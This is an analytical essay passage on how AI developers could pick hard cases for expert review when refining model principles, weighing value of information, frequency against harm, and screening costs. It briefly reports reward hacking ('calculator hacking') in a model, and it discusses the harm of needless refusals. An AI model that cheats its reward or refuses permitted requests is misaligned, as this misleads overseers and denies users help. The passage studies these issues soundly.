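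A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses value of information, the two-draft test or expected model change to choose cases for refining AI principles. Nobody has shown that ranking cases this way leads to better principles. Related work applies value of information to narrower decisions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have AI agents weigh the expected benefit of asking a user a question against the effort it demands. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) lists the same calculation as a way to decide whether to check a model's contribution before acting on it.

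### How much the guesses matter

The priors are guesses, so the table shows how changing the inputs affects three cases from earlier sections. All the numbers are invented. At the baseline, the panel is 85% accurate. The father's request has a prior of 0.3, and a wrong rule causes a loss of 100 units in total. The request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions has a prior of 0.5 and a loss of 30, and the synthetic biology study plan has a prior of 0.1 and a loss of 400.

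| Inputs | Father's request | Regional pricing | Biology study plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Panel 95% accurate | 25 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Panel 75% accurate | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Father's prior 0.2 | 5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Biology prior 0.2 | 15 | 10.5 | 20 |
| Replacing a sound biology rule costs 80 | 15 | 10.5 | 23.2 |

Each of the three cases comes first in at least two rows, so the inputs are too uncertain to support an exact ranking. It makes more sense to calculate each case's value over a plausible range of inputs, send the cases that score well across most of that range to the panel, and drop those that stay near zero throughout. A case with a total cost of 5 is worth at most 2.5, whatever its prior. The biology case's value jumps from 0 to 20 when its prior doubles, so a better estimate of that prior, perhaps from a few inexpensive ratings, should come before any decision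 about the panel.

Verdicts can also be used to check the priors. If the writers give each of 50 rules a 0.3 prior probability of being wrong, a panel that is 85% accurate should reject about 18 of them. If it rejects 30, the priors are probably too low.

The panel's accuracy is harder to check because hard cases have no answer key. One option is to give some cases to a second panel. If each panel is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Shared mistakes would raise that figure and make the panels look more accurate than they are. The wording of the question can also affect their verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" at different rates, although it treats the two statements as logically equivalent. If informed experts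 remain divided, there may be no single right verdict against which to measure accuracy.

A more serious objection is that L hides moral judgments. In the last row of the table, the biology case moves from last place to first because someone set the loss from replacing a sound rule at 80 units instead of 400. If the new rule would be stricter, choosing the lower figure means judging that needless refusals do little harm, and a student who wants to learn the subject may disagree. The arithmetic can't settle that dispute, but writing down the two losses separately at least gives the student a number to challenge, which an intuitive ranking doesn't. The next section explains how to build L from frequency and harm.

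Some would also object that a panel's reasons matter more than its answer. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles from people's reasons and values, judges a constitution partly by whether its principles contradict each other, which a count of changed outcomes doesn't measure. The objection holds for the simple example, where the panel only accepts or rejects a rule. But the method can include reasons if the writers prepare a draft for each plausible combination of answer and reason. Suppose everyone expects the panel to decline the father's request. It might decline because the messages are also the friend's, or because the father obtained them secretly. The first reason would lead to a rule that protects the friend even if the daughter agrees to share, while the second would lead to a rule that no longer applies once she agrees.

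Callander and Clark reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, the best case often has a predictable ruling, because lower courts learn not only the ruling but also how far the outcome lies from the boundary. They suggest this explains why courts sometimes hear cases whose result seems hardly in doubt. No calculation of this kind can include the value of a reason that nobody thought of beforehand, since the writers can't draft a revision for it.

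## Weighing how often a case arises against how much harm it can do

The loss L in the previous section depends on how many times a kind of case arises and how much harm a wrong answer does each time:

expected harm = occurrences per month × harm per occurrence

Suppose class A has 200,000 requests a month, and a wrong answer to one of them does 1 unit of harm. Class B has 40 requests a month, but a wrong answer does 10,000 units. Multiplying frequency by harm gives 400,000 units a month for B and 200,000 for A, although A arises 5,000 times as often. If someone overstated B's severity twofold, the two classes actually tie. If they overstated it threefold, B's true total is about 133,000 and A ranks higher.

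The harm in this formula is the difference the answer makes, which can be small even when the subject is serious. For example, a person may be in grave danger, but the choice between two kind replies may hardly affect them. Even a class of cases with a high total merits expert adjudication only if a verdict might change the rule.

### Counting real conversations

A developer can count how often each kind of request arises without staff reading private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar conversations, a model describes each group, and another check removes descriptions that still reveal something private. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. Running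 it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is much less useful for rare cases, because it discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. With that cutoff, class B, at 40 conversations a month, would disappear from a monthly count even if the system processed every conversation. Sampling makes rare cases even harder to find. If an assistant handled a billion conversations a month, a random sample of a million would include about 200 from class A but have only a 4% chance of including any from class B. A developer therefore has to search for rare, grave cases directly, usually with a classifier that flags them.

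Some users are missing from the count. Clio's published results leave out business customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. A father who uploaded screenshots of his daughter's messages could not appear in that count, though he could if he had pasted in the text.

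Complaints and incident reports fill some of these gaps, but only when someone notices a problem and reports it. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful posts mainly because nobody detected or reported them. Cases involving chatbots can go unnoticed too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents learned only months later, after a friend looked through her laptop, that she had told ChatGPT what she had hidden from them and from her therapist. Because cases can go unnoticed for so long, reports are poor evidence of how often a kind of case arises, though they are good evidence that it exists.

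### Generated cases and new uses

Generated cases don't show how often a dilemma arises in practice. The stress test could contain forty versions of one dilemma because of how the models wrote scenarios, even if users never face it. Real conversations don't show frequency either once someone has selected them for difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its mental health tests around cases its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

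Williams and colleagues found that prompts chosen for making earlier models misbehave are poor predictors of ordinary use. Their alternative replays past conversations up to a user's message and has a new model write the next answer. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions from the chosen prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

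One way to estimate how often a generated case arises is to match it to a group of real conversations and use that group's count. The father's request might belong with "parents asking about a child's private messages". The count is an upper limit, since many of those parents will have permission to read what they share.

Past use is a weaker guide when a product changes. Users don't ask an assistant to search a phone backup until it can open one, and a version for teenagers brings in people whose needs the old counts may barely reflect. Replay forecasts usually fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, a form of cheating on the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from imperfect imitation of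 the model's tools. With perfect imitation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that users' requests didn't change much between versions. But these were successive versions of one product over about seven months, so a developer launching something new can't infer much from the result.

### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates of how often grave cases arise. It reports shares but no count of users, so the last column below uses the figure of 900 million weekly users from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026).

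| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

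The last column also combines shares and a user count from different dates. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer shares. Its February post has none, and NPR still relied on the 2025 figure in August 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, as described in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, seems to focus on time spent and features used.

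Rare events are also hard to measure, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change the numbers. Suppose 700 of a million users are at risk, and a classifier catches 90% of them, or 630, but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The false positives add about 1,000 people, so the measured share is 0.16% when the true share is 0.07%. The measured share can also be too low, because some people hide their distress or express it indirectly.

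If frequency were the only consideration, experts would rarely see conversations about suicide. Clio found that web and mobile app development alone made up over 10% of a sample of Claude conversations, about 200 times the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two companies, and one is a share of conversations while the other is a share of messages. On these figures, conversations about suicide carry more expected harm if a wrong answer in one does more than 200 times as much damage as bad advice about an app, and few people would doubt that it does.

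OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians to write ideal answers, analyze and rate the models' responses, and give general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses, about one for every 750 people counted in the table's suicide row in a single week. They found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. Even with professional training, they reached the same conclusion about a response only 71% to 77% of the time.

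These figures measure how often the subject arises, not how often the assistant handles it badly. In automated tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, 9% of the new model's answers fell short. Multiplying that rate by 1.35 million wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of inadequate answers, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The company estimated that inadequate answers about self-harm in real traffic had fallen by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate they fell from.

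The company has since turned to more common problems as well. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a new benchmark that drew on more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships as well as crises. A bad answer in an everyday conversation probably does less harm than one in a crisis, but many more people could receive one.

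An overall share can also hide problems in one group. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that clinical experts had identified 201 of the prompts as needing crisis resources. The share of answers to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. OpenAI replied that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work, but the reason it gave concerned delays in activating parental controls. The institute's tests don't show how often teenagers write such prompts, and OpenAI's 2025 shares don't separate teenagers from adults.

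### Putting a number on severity

Facebook, now Meta, adopted much the same formula for harmful posts. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* (2018), Schultz, then the company's head of analytics, multiplied the views of violating content by the impact of each view. He conceded that Facebook could count views but couldn't numerically compare the impact of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images. The company ranked categories of harm instead, which he compared to triage in an emergency room. For example, it put a naked photograph posted by a man seeking revenge on a former partner ahead of ordinary nudity.

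Developers could use a similar severity scale. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted one from Britain's National Health Service. It runs from minimal injuries that need no time off work to death or permanent harm, and the researchers made each step ten times as severe as the one below. The scale is easy to use, but misplacing class B by one step would change its total to 40,000 or 4 million, so the scale can't establish whether A or B comes first. Asking several people to place each class independently would at least show whether the order depends on who rates them.

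Models may not be a good substitute for those people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when harmful content wasn't blocked, it was usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test of six major models with 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. The father's request could be one of these. A model might rate it as a dispute about privacy and overlook that his daughter has eaten little for a month.

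### Review queues at Meta

Meta ranks posts for human review by severity, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break its rules. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives posts about terrorism and suicide, and rule-breaking posts that are going viral, as examples of what reviewers should see first. Before Meta adopted this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on posts users had reported, many of which were harmless or clearly within the rules.

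Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the system may remove a post automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and that less certain cases go to people. A docket for refining principles should give even more weight to uncertainty, because the writers learn nothing about the text from a clear violation. Speed of sharing doesn't apply directly to chatbots, since usually only one person sees each answer. The closest equivalent is a sudden rise in similar requests, for instance after a new feature launches or a prompt spreads online.

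### Risk matrices

Many organizations avoid explicit numbers by using a risk matrix, a table that gives each combination of frequency and severity categories a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating. When severe hazards tend to be rare, matrices can do worse than a random ranking.

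Vatanpour and colleagues explain how this happens with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a product of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a product of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low. When the two add up to 0.75, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low.

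The researchers then used Canadian data to test the idea on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Risks rated low differed a thousandfold, but every infection rated medium posed a greater risk than any rated low. Errors in the order appeared only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the general pattern. They concluded that matrices can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it.

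Hard cases probably follow the same pattern, since developers have already worked to make the gravest failures rare. Classes A and B would both land in a middle category, A for its frequency and B for its severity, and the matrix would not show that one may matter twice as much as the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favor matrices when they have little data. A rough range for each number would be more useful then, because it shows how uncertain the order is.

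### Whether small harms add up

Cox treats the product of frequency and harm as the correct measure of risk, which is open to dispute. According to an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, one limitation of risk matrices is that no number of low risks can equal a medium one, but someone who doubts that small harms add up would consider this a merit.

The doubt arises because nobody experiences the total. If each person in class A loses a few minutes, none of them could reasonably ask to go ahead of somebody who might die, and it is hard to see why 200,000 such people could. The usual reply is that people accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences, such as driving to a restaurant, and most would object to a rule against this. A compromise is to let small harms outweigh only harms of similar seriousness. But harms range in small steps from a wasted minute to a death,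 so at some point the compromise has to reject a trade almost identical to one it allows.

The objection to adding up trivial harms applies only if Class A's harm really is wasted time. If a unit of harm instead represents a small chance of death, both classes involve deaths. For example, if a death counts as a million units, Class A's single unit could represent a one-in-a-million chance of death, and its 200,000 requests would account for 0.2 expected deaths a month. Class B's 10,000 units could represent a 1% chance of death, and its 40 requests would account for 0.4 expected deaths a month.

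Irreversible harm may also deserve extra weight. If a wrong answer costs someone a refund, the company can correct the rule and pay the money back, but it can't undo a death. If the severity score already includes permanence, though, the extra weight would count it twice. Even then, when two classes have equal totals, it makes sense to hear the irreversible one first, because the reversible one can wait for a later panel with little added harm.

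Any ranking by total harm puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose 1,000 speakers of a minority language together make 500 requests a month, and a wrong answer to each does 20 units of harm. The total is 10,000 units, a twentieth of class A's, but the harm per person is 10 units, compared with 0.002 for class A's total spread over 100 million users. Privacy rules can make this worse, because a system like Clio discards the smallest groups to protect them. Calculating harm per person within each language or age group would help, as long as the group is large enough to count safely. Looking within each language, Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern care for the elderly.

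### Three rules for filling the docket

The table adds this language group, as class C, and a remote catastrophe, as class D. All the numbers are invented.

| Class | Occurrences per month | Harm per occurrence | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frequent, minor | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| B: rare, grave | 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| C: small language group | 500 | 20 | 10,000 |
| D: remote catastrophe | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

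If the panel has time for two classes, ranking by expected harm selects B and A. This uses the panel's time well when the estimates are sound, but a modest error in estimated severity can reverse the order. The ranking also leaves out C every month, however badly the assistant serves that group.

A severity threshold of 5,000 units selects B and D. It protects people from grave harm without requiring anyone to decide how many wasted minutes equal a death. But it treats D, which arises about once in 80 years, as equal to B, whose expected harm is 400 times greater. It would also exclude A even if A became a hundred times more common, and it gives anyone who wants a case heard a reason to describe it as grave.

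Reserved places give each class at least one hearing before the rest of the docket is filled, so C is finally heard. But the result depends on how someone divides the cases into classes. Splitting A into five subjects would give it five places. A reserved place may also go to a case whose verdict would change nothing.

Combining these methods would avoid the worst of these errors. On a docket of 20 cases, the developer might reserve four places for groups underrepresented in the count and fill the other 16 with the cases that rank highest on expected harm multiplied by the chance that the verdict changes the rule. When a case crosses the severity threshold, the developer could estimate its frequency more carefully instead of automatically granting it a hearing. Four is an arbitrary number, but publishing it would let people argue about it.

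### The cost of refusing

The calculations so far count only the harm of answering when the assistant should have declined or taken more care. Refusing a reasonable request, such as one for a study plan, also does harm, but incident reports rarely record it because the user usually closes the window without reporting it.

The harm done by needless refusals can reverse the case for a strict rule. Suppose class B's 40 dangerous requests look exactly like 80,000 harmless ones, and each needless refusal does 5 units of harm. Refusing both the dangerous and the harmless requests would cause as much harm as it prevented, 400,000 units. If each needless refusal did 10 units of harm, the strict rule would cause twice as much harm as it prevented.

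Refusals are fairly easy to count. Clio can show the share of refusals in each group of conversations, and Anthropic used it to find subjects on which its safety classifiers intervened too often. The harm of each refusal is harder to estimate. A student who is refused a study plan may find one in a textbook, while a person who is refused advice on staying safe from a violent partner may not ask anyone else. A developer could ask a sample of refused users whether they found help elsewhere, although those who gave up may be the least likely to reply.

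## Dividing the budget among AI screening, crowd raters and expert panels

Estimates of harm and of what a verdict would change determine the ranking of cases, and the budget determines how many, starting from the top, get a hearing. The budget also has to pay for the ranking itself. AI screening, crowd raters and expert panels differ greatly in price, and each can settle questions the others can't.

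### What a judgment costs

AI judgments are cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and about 4 cents per 1,000 for Jev, the decision model whose confident errors other models tended to repeat.

Published pay rates for people are much harder to find. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) compares $5 for a human judgment with a cent or less for a model, but only as an illustration. A developer will probably have to calculate the price of an expert panel from the hours it takes. The rates in the following example are invented. Suppose four experts each spend an hour on a case, half of it reading and half in discussion, at $150 an hour. A facilitator who prepares the file and writes up the reasons adds another $150, so the case costs $750. Five crowd raters who each spend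 five minutes on the same case at $24 an hour cost $10 in total.

Expert time also depends on access, not just money. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on executive decisions, notes that adding newer models to such a study becomes infeasible once the organization loses access to the people who did the judging.

Five random raters cost $10 and tell a developer roughly what a majority of the public would say. If 70% of the public would accept an answer, most of the five will still reject it about 16% of the time. Using 17 raters cuts that to about 4% but raises the price to $34. Neither group can say whether secretly reading a teenager's messages makes her less likely to ask for help later. A psychologist may know, but a panel of four experts can't represent the public, however long they deliberate.

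### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the Model Spec using crowd judgments. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. They didn't read the Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests on which reasonable people might want different behavior, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests, which gave it some influence over the result, a point covered in a later section.

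OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because the model had to fill gaps in the Spec and had earlier trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec's content.

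The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into revisions. In one, a model proposed new wording, the ranking model applied it, and the team kept the proposals that brought the ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but one researcher can't read all the responses from a much larger crowd.

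OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set others aside. Some changes clarified ambiguous wording where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, while others would have changed a principle. Internal reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It concluded that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input, which supports using crowds and experts in sequence.

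Participants' reasons may be more useful than their rankings. In the same study, participants rated six prepared criteria for each request, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as a dataset of 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria, with about 17 people per request. At the invented price of $2 per person per case, collecting these responses would have cost about $33,000.

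The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another to explain the Islamic context. The core version contains neither. Triage needs the full version because an expert panel can see from such conflicts what people disagree about.

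Even the core version contains criteria that are in tension. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Averaging the ratings can't determine which criterion should take priority.

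To test whether the crowd-written criteria predict preferences, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's average preferences fairly well but individual preferences poorly.

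### A $60,000 plan

This example and its prices are invented. A developer has $60,000 and 10,000 hard cases. Experts alone could judge 80 of them at $750 each. Crowd raters alone could judge 6,000 at $10 each, but nobody would answer the specialist questions. A staged plan uses AI screening, crowd raters and experts.

| Stage | Cases | Price per case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
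| Crowd raters | 1,500 (1,000 flagged, 500 drawn at random from the rest) | $10 | $15,000 |
| Expert panel | 53 (40 flagged, 13 from the random group) | $750 | $39,750 |
| Total | | | $59,750 |

At GPT-6 Astra's measured fee, $0.50 buys about 40 judgments per case. The random group is there to reveal what the screening misses. The 53 verdicts come from a selective process, so they need reweighting before they can describe the whole pool, as the next section explains.

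To compare the plans, suppose that 200 of the 10,000 cases are useful, meaning that an expert verdict on them would change the text. If the experts hear 80 cases chosen at random, they can expect one or two useful ones. Now suppose the AI screening flags 1,000 cases, including 120 of the useful ones, and the crowd raters then mark 75% of those 120 and 10% of the other 880 for expert attention. That leaves 90 useful cases and 88 others. If the experts hear 40 of these 178 cases, about 20 will be useful.

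The next table changes one assumption at a time and adjusts the number of expert hearings to fit the budget. About a quarter of the hearings always go to unflagged cases.

| Change | Expert hearings | Useful flagged cases heard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 20 |
| Experts cost $1,500 a case | 26 | 10 |
| Crowd ratings cost $20 a case | 33 | 13 |
| AI screening costs $0.05 a case | 59 | 22 |
| No crowd ratings | 73 | 7 |
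| Crowd raters mark 30% of the other cases | 53 | 10 |
| AI screening catches 60 useful cases instead of 120 | 53 | 13 |

Cheaper AI screening barely helps, because expert panels take two-thirds of the budget. The crowd ratings are worth their $15,000 only if raters can recognize which cases need an expert. If the raters chose at random, the panel would hear roughly five useful flagged cases, fewer than if the developer had skipped the crowd and paid for more hearings.

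On these assumptions, the plan also pays for more crowd ratings than it needs, since raters mark 178 cases and the expert docket has only 40 places. Rating 300 flagged cases instead of 1,000 would still fill the docket and would save $7,000, enough for nine more expert hearings. Rating all 1,000 makes sense if the developer uses the surplus, for instance to choose the 40 marked cases with the highest expected harm. If the price of crowd ratings doubled, it would be better to rate fewer cases than to cut expert hearings.

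A failure in the screening would be hard to notice. If the screening catches 60 useful cases instead of 120, the random group of 500 contains about eight useful cases instead of four. Raters would mark about 50 others in that group either way, so the 13 cases that reach the experts would contain about 1.4 useful ones on average instead of 0.8. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Hiding 100 old cases whose verdicts changed the text in the pool, and counting how many the screening flags, would add a second check for $50, although it would test only for the kinds of fault that people have already found.

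Saha and colleagues propose a more efficient way to spend the AI screening budget. A model often scores the same case differently each time, so screeners repeat the question and average the scores. Their method sends each new query to the case with the highest ratio of score variance to queries already made. A case whose scores have four times the variance of another's therefore receives four times as many queries. On a public set of rated answers, the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the queries.

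The writers would also be wise to save perhaps ten of the 53 expert hearings until they have redrafted the text. Otherwise they may have none left for the cases that the new wording creates.

### Passing uncertain cases upward

The staged plan fixes the number of cases at each stage in advance. Escalation instead lets an inexpensive judge rule on the cases where it is confident and pass the others to a better one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version with a statistical guarantee, for models that choose the better of two texts. It works as follows:

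1. People judge a calibration set, usually about 500 cases in their tests.
2. The model judges the same cases and receives a confidence score for each. Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues show the model several sets of example judgments, each standing for a different annotator, and average its answers. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.
3. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the developer checks how often the model disagreed with the human majority above that threshold, and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. The threshold comes down until that upper bound exceeds the permitted rate.
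4. On new cases, the model rules only above the threshold. It passes the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold, and the last model leaves its uncertain cases undecided.

For example, suppose the developer wants at least 90% agreement and will accept a 10% chance that the calibration set was misleading. At a threshold of 0.9, the model labels 200 calibration cases, and 12 of its labels (6%) differ from people's. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is 8.8%, so this threshold is acceptable. At 0.8, the model labels 260 cases, and 22 of its labels (8.5%) differ. That is below 10%, but the upper bound is 11.1%, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

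The guarantee is that the models will agree with the human majority on at least the target share of the cases they judge, with the chosen probability (90% here). It doesn't cover any individual case or the cases they decline to judge. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a fairly mild departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs.

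On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, a chain of three models met the target in 91% of runs and judged 63% of the pairs. People also disagreed more about the pairs the models left unjudged. These were 2024 models, and newer ones could probably judge more. But if a chain judged 63% of the 10,000 cases in the plan, it would leave 3,700 unjudged. Crowd ratings for all of those would cost $37,000, and the developer would still need to rank them.

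Calibrating for agreement with experts is expensive. At $750 a case, 500 expert verdicts cost $375,000, more than six times the whole budget, while 500 crowd verdicts cost $5,000. A smaller calibration set can work, but only if the model makes almost no errors. Under the 90% target above, the set would need to include at least 22 confident model judgments, all matching the experts' verdicts. The expert verdicts on the 40 flagged cases wouldn't qualify, because the developer selected those cases for being unusual. In practice, a developer on this budget could guarantee agreement with crowd raters but not with experts.

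Agreement with past verdicts also doesn't make a verdict right. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. A model calibrated on those doctors' verdicts could have met a 90% agreement target while recommending concealment with high confidence, which most doctors now consider wrong. Past verdicts also may not address new moral questions. If an assistant calibrated on verdicts about pasted messages gains the ability to search a child's phone backup, the guarantee doesn't cover those searches. The model may still assign high confidence to its answers, because the new requests can resemble old ones.

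Results from 2026 show that escalation can save a lot of money on questions with known answers. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this method escalated 31% of the decisions to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two new sets of harder questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the decisions and saved only a quarter of the fee. The researchers set the confidence threshold for those sets using 100 labeled examples from each, so even an inexpensive judge needs some local calibration.

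Confidence was a worse guide to correctness when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. On free text with no reference to check against, every language model tested performed close to chance but was still confident. Hard cases resemble that free text more than they resemble mathematics or fact-checking. Uncertain decisions also went to a stronger model instead of to people, so a fault that both models share would go uncorrected.

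### How far AI judgments can stretch expert ones

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers experts would accept. It could collect a few expert verdicts and thousands of AI ones, and use the cases that have both to correct the AI's bias:

estimate = average AI score on the large set + average of (expert score − AI score) on the small set

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far AI judgments can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed. If ρ is the correlation between the AI and expert scores, n expert verdicts combined with any number of AI judgments are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) expert verdicts alone. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the AI judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives acceptable answers. In that situation, AI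 judgments can at best halve the number of expert verdicts needed.

The real saving is often much smaller, even when the judge looks accurate. Suppose experts would accept 90% of a model's answers, and an AI judge accepts 90% of those good answers but also 60% of the bad ones. The judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time, mostly because both accept the good answers. But it is poor at finding bad ones, so ρ² is only about 0.07, and 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's give about as much information as 108 expert verdicts alone.

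The limit applies to an unbiased estimate of an average from randomly drawn cases, and sampling separately within groups of similar cases might do somewhat better. It also assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as that model, the maximum saving rises from twofold to fourfold. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the saving exceeded twofold only when strong models judged much weaker ones. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit applies equally to crowd raters whose majority is often wrong.

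This result doesn't limit AI screening for triage, because triage searches for useful cases instead of estimating an average. In the $60,000 plan, screening raises the share of useful cases sixfold, from 2% to 12%. A developer can therefore use AI to choose which cases experts review and still need nearly as many expert verdicts as it would without AI to measure how often a model goes wrong.

AI judges are also least reliable on the cases they disagree on. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and whether they supported it. Many of the claims contained deliberate errors. The models were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer confirmed these. The reviewer then settled the other 378, where individual models matched the reviewer's decisions 38% to 85%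 of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on factual support.

No single model could have replaced the reviewer on the disputed decisions, even though checking a citation is a much narrower task than judging a moral dilemma. A majority vote would help with some of them, since 44% had only one dissenter, but a lone dissenter can be right. The unanimous decisions are more encouraging because the reviewer had little to correct. However, one person reviewed them with the models' answers already in place, which may have made agreement more likely.

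Clearer instructions could also prevent many of the disputes, which concerned pages that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. The existing instructions didn't clearly separate relevance from factual support. Before paying someone to settle all 263 relevance disputes, it would make sense to settle a few, clarify the instructions and run the models again. Price didn't predict quality. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance at roughly a twentieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer may get more from several inexpensive models than from one expensive one.

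### When crowds should have the final word

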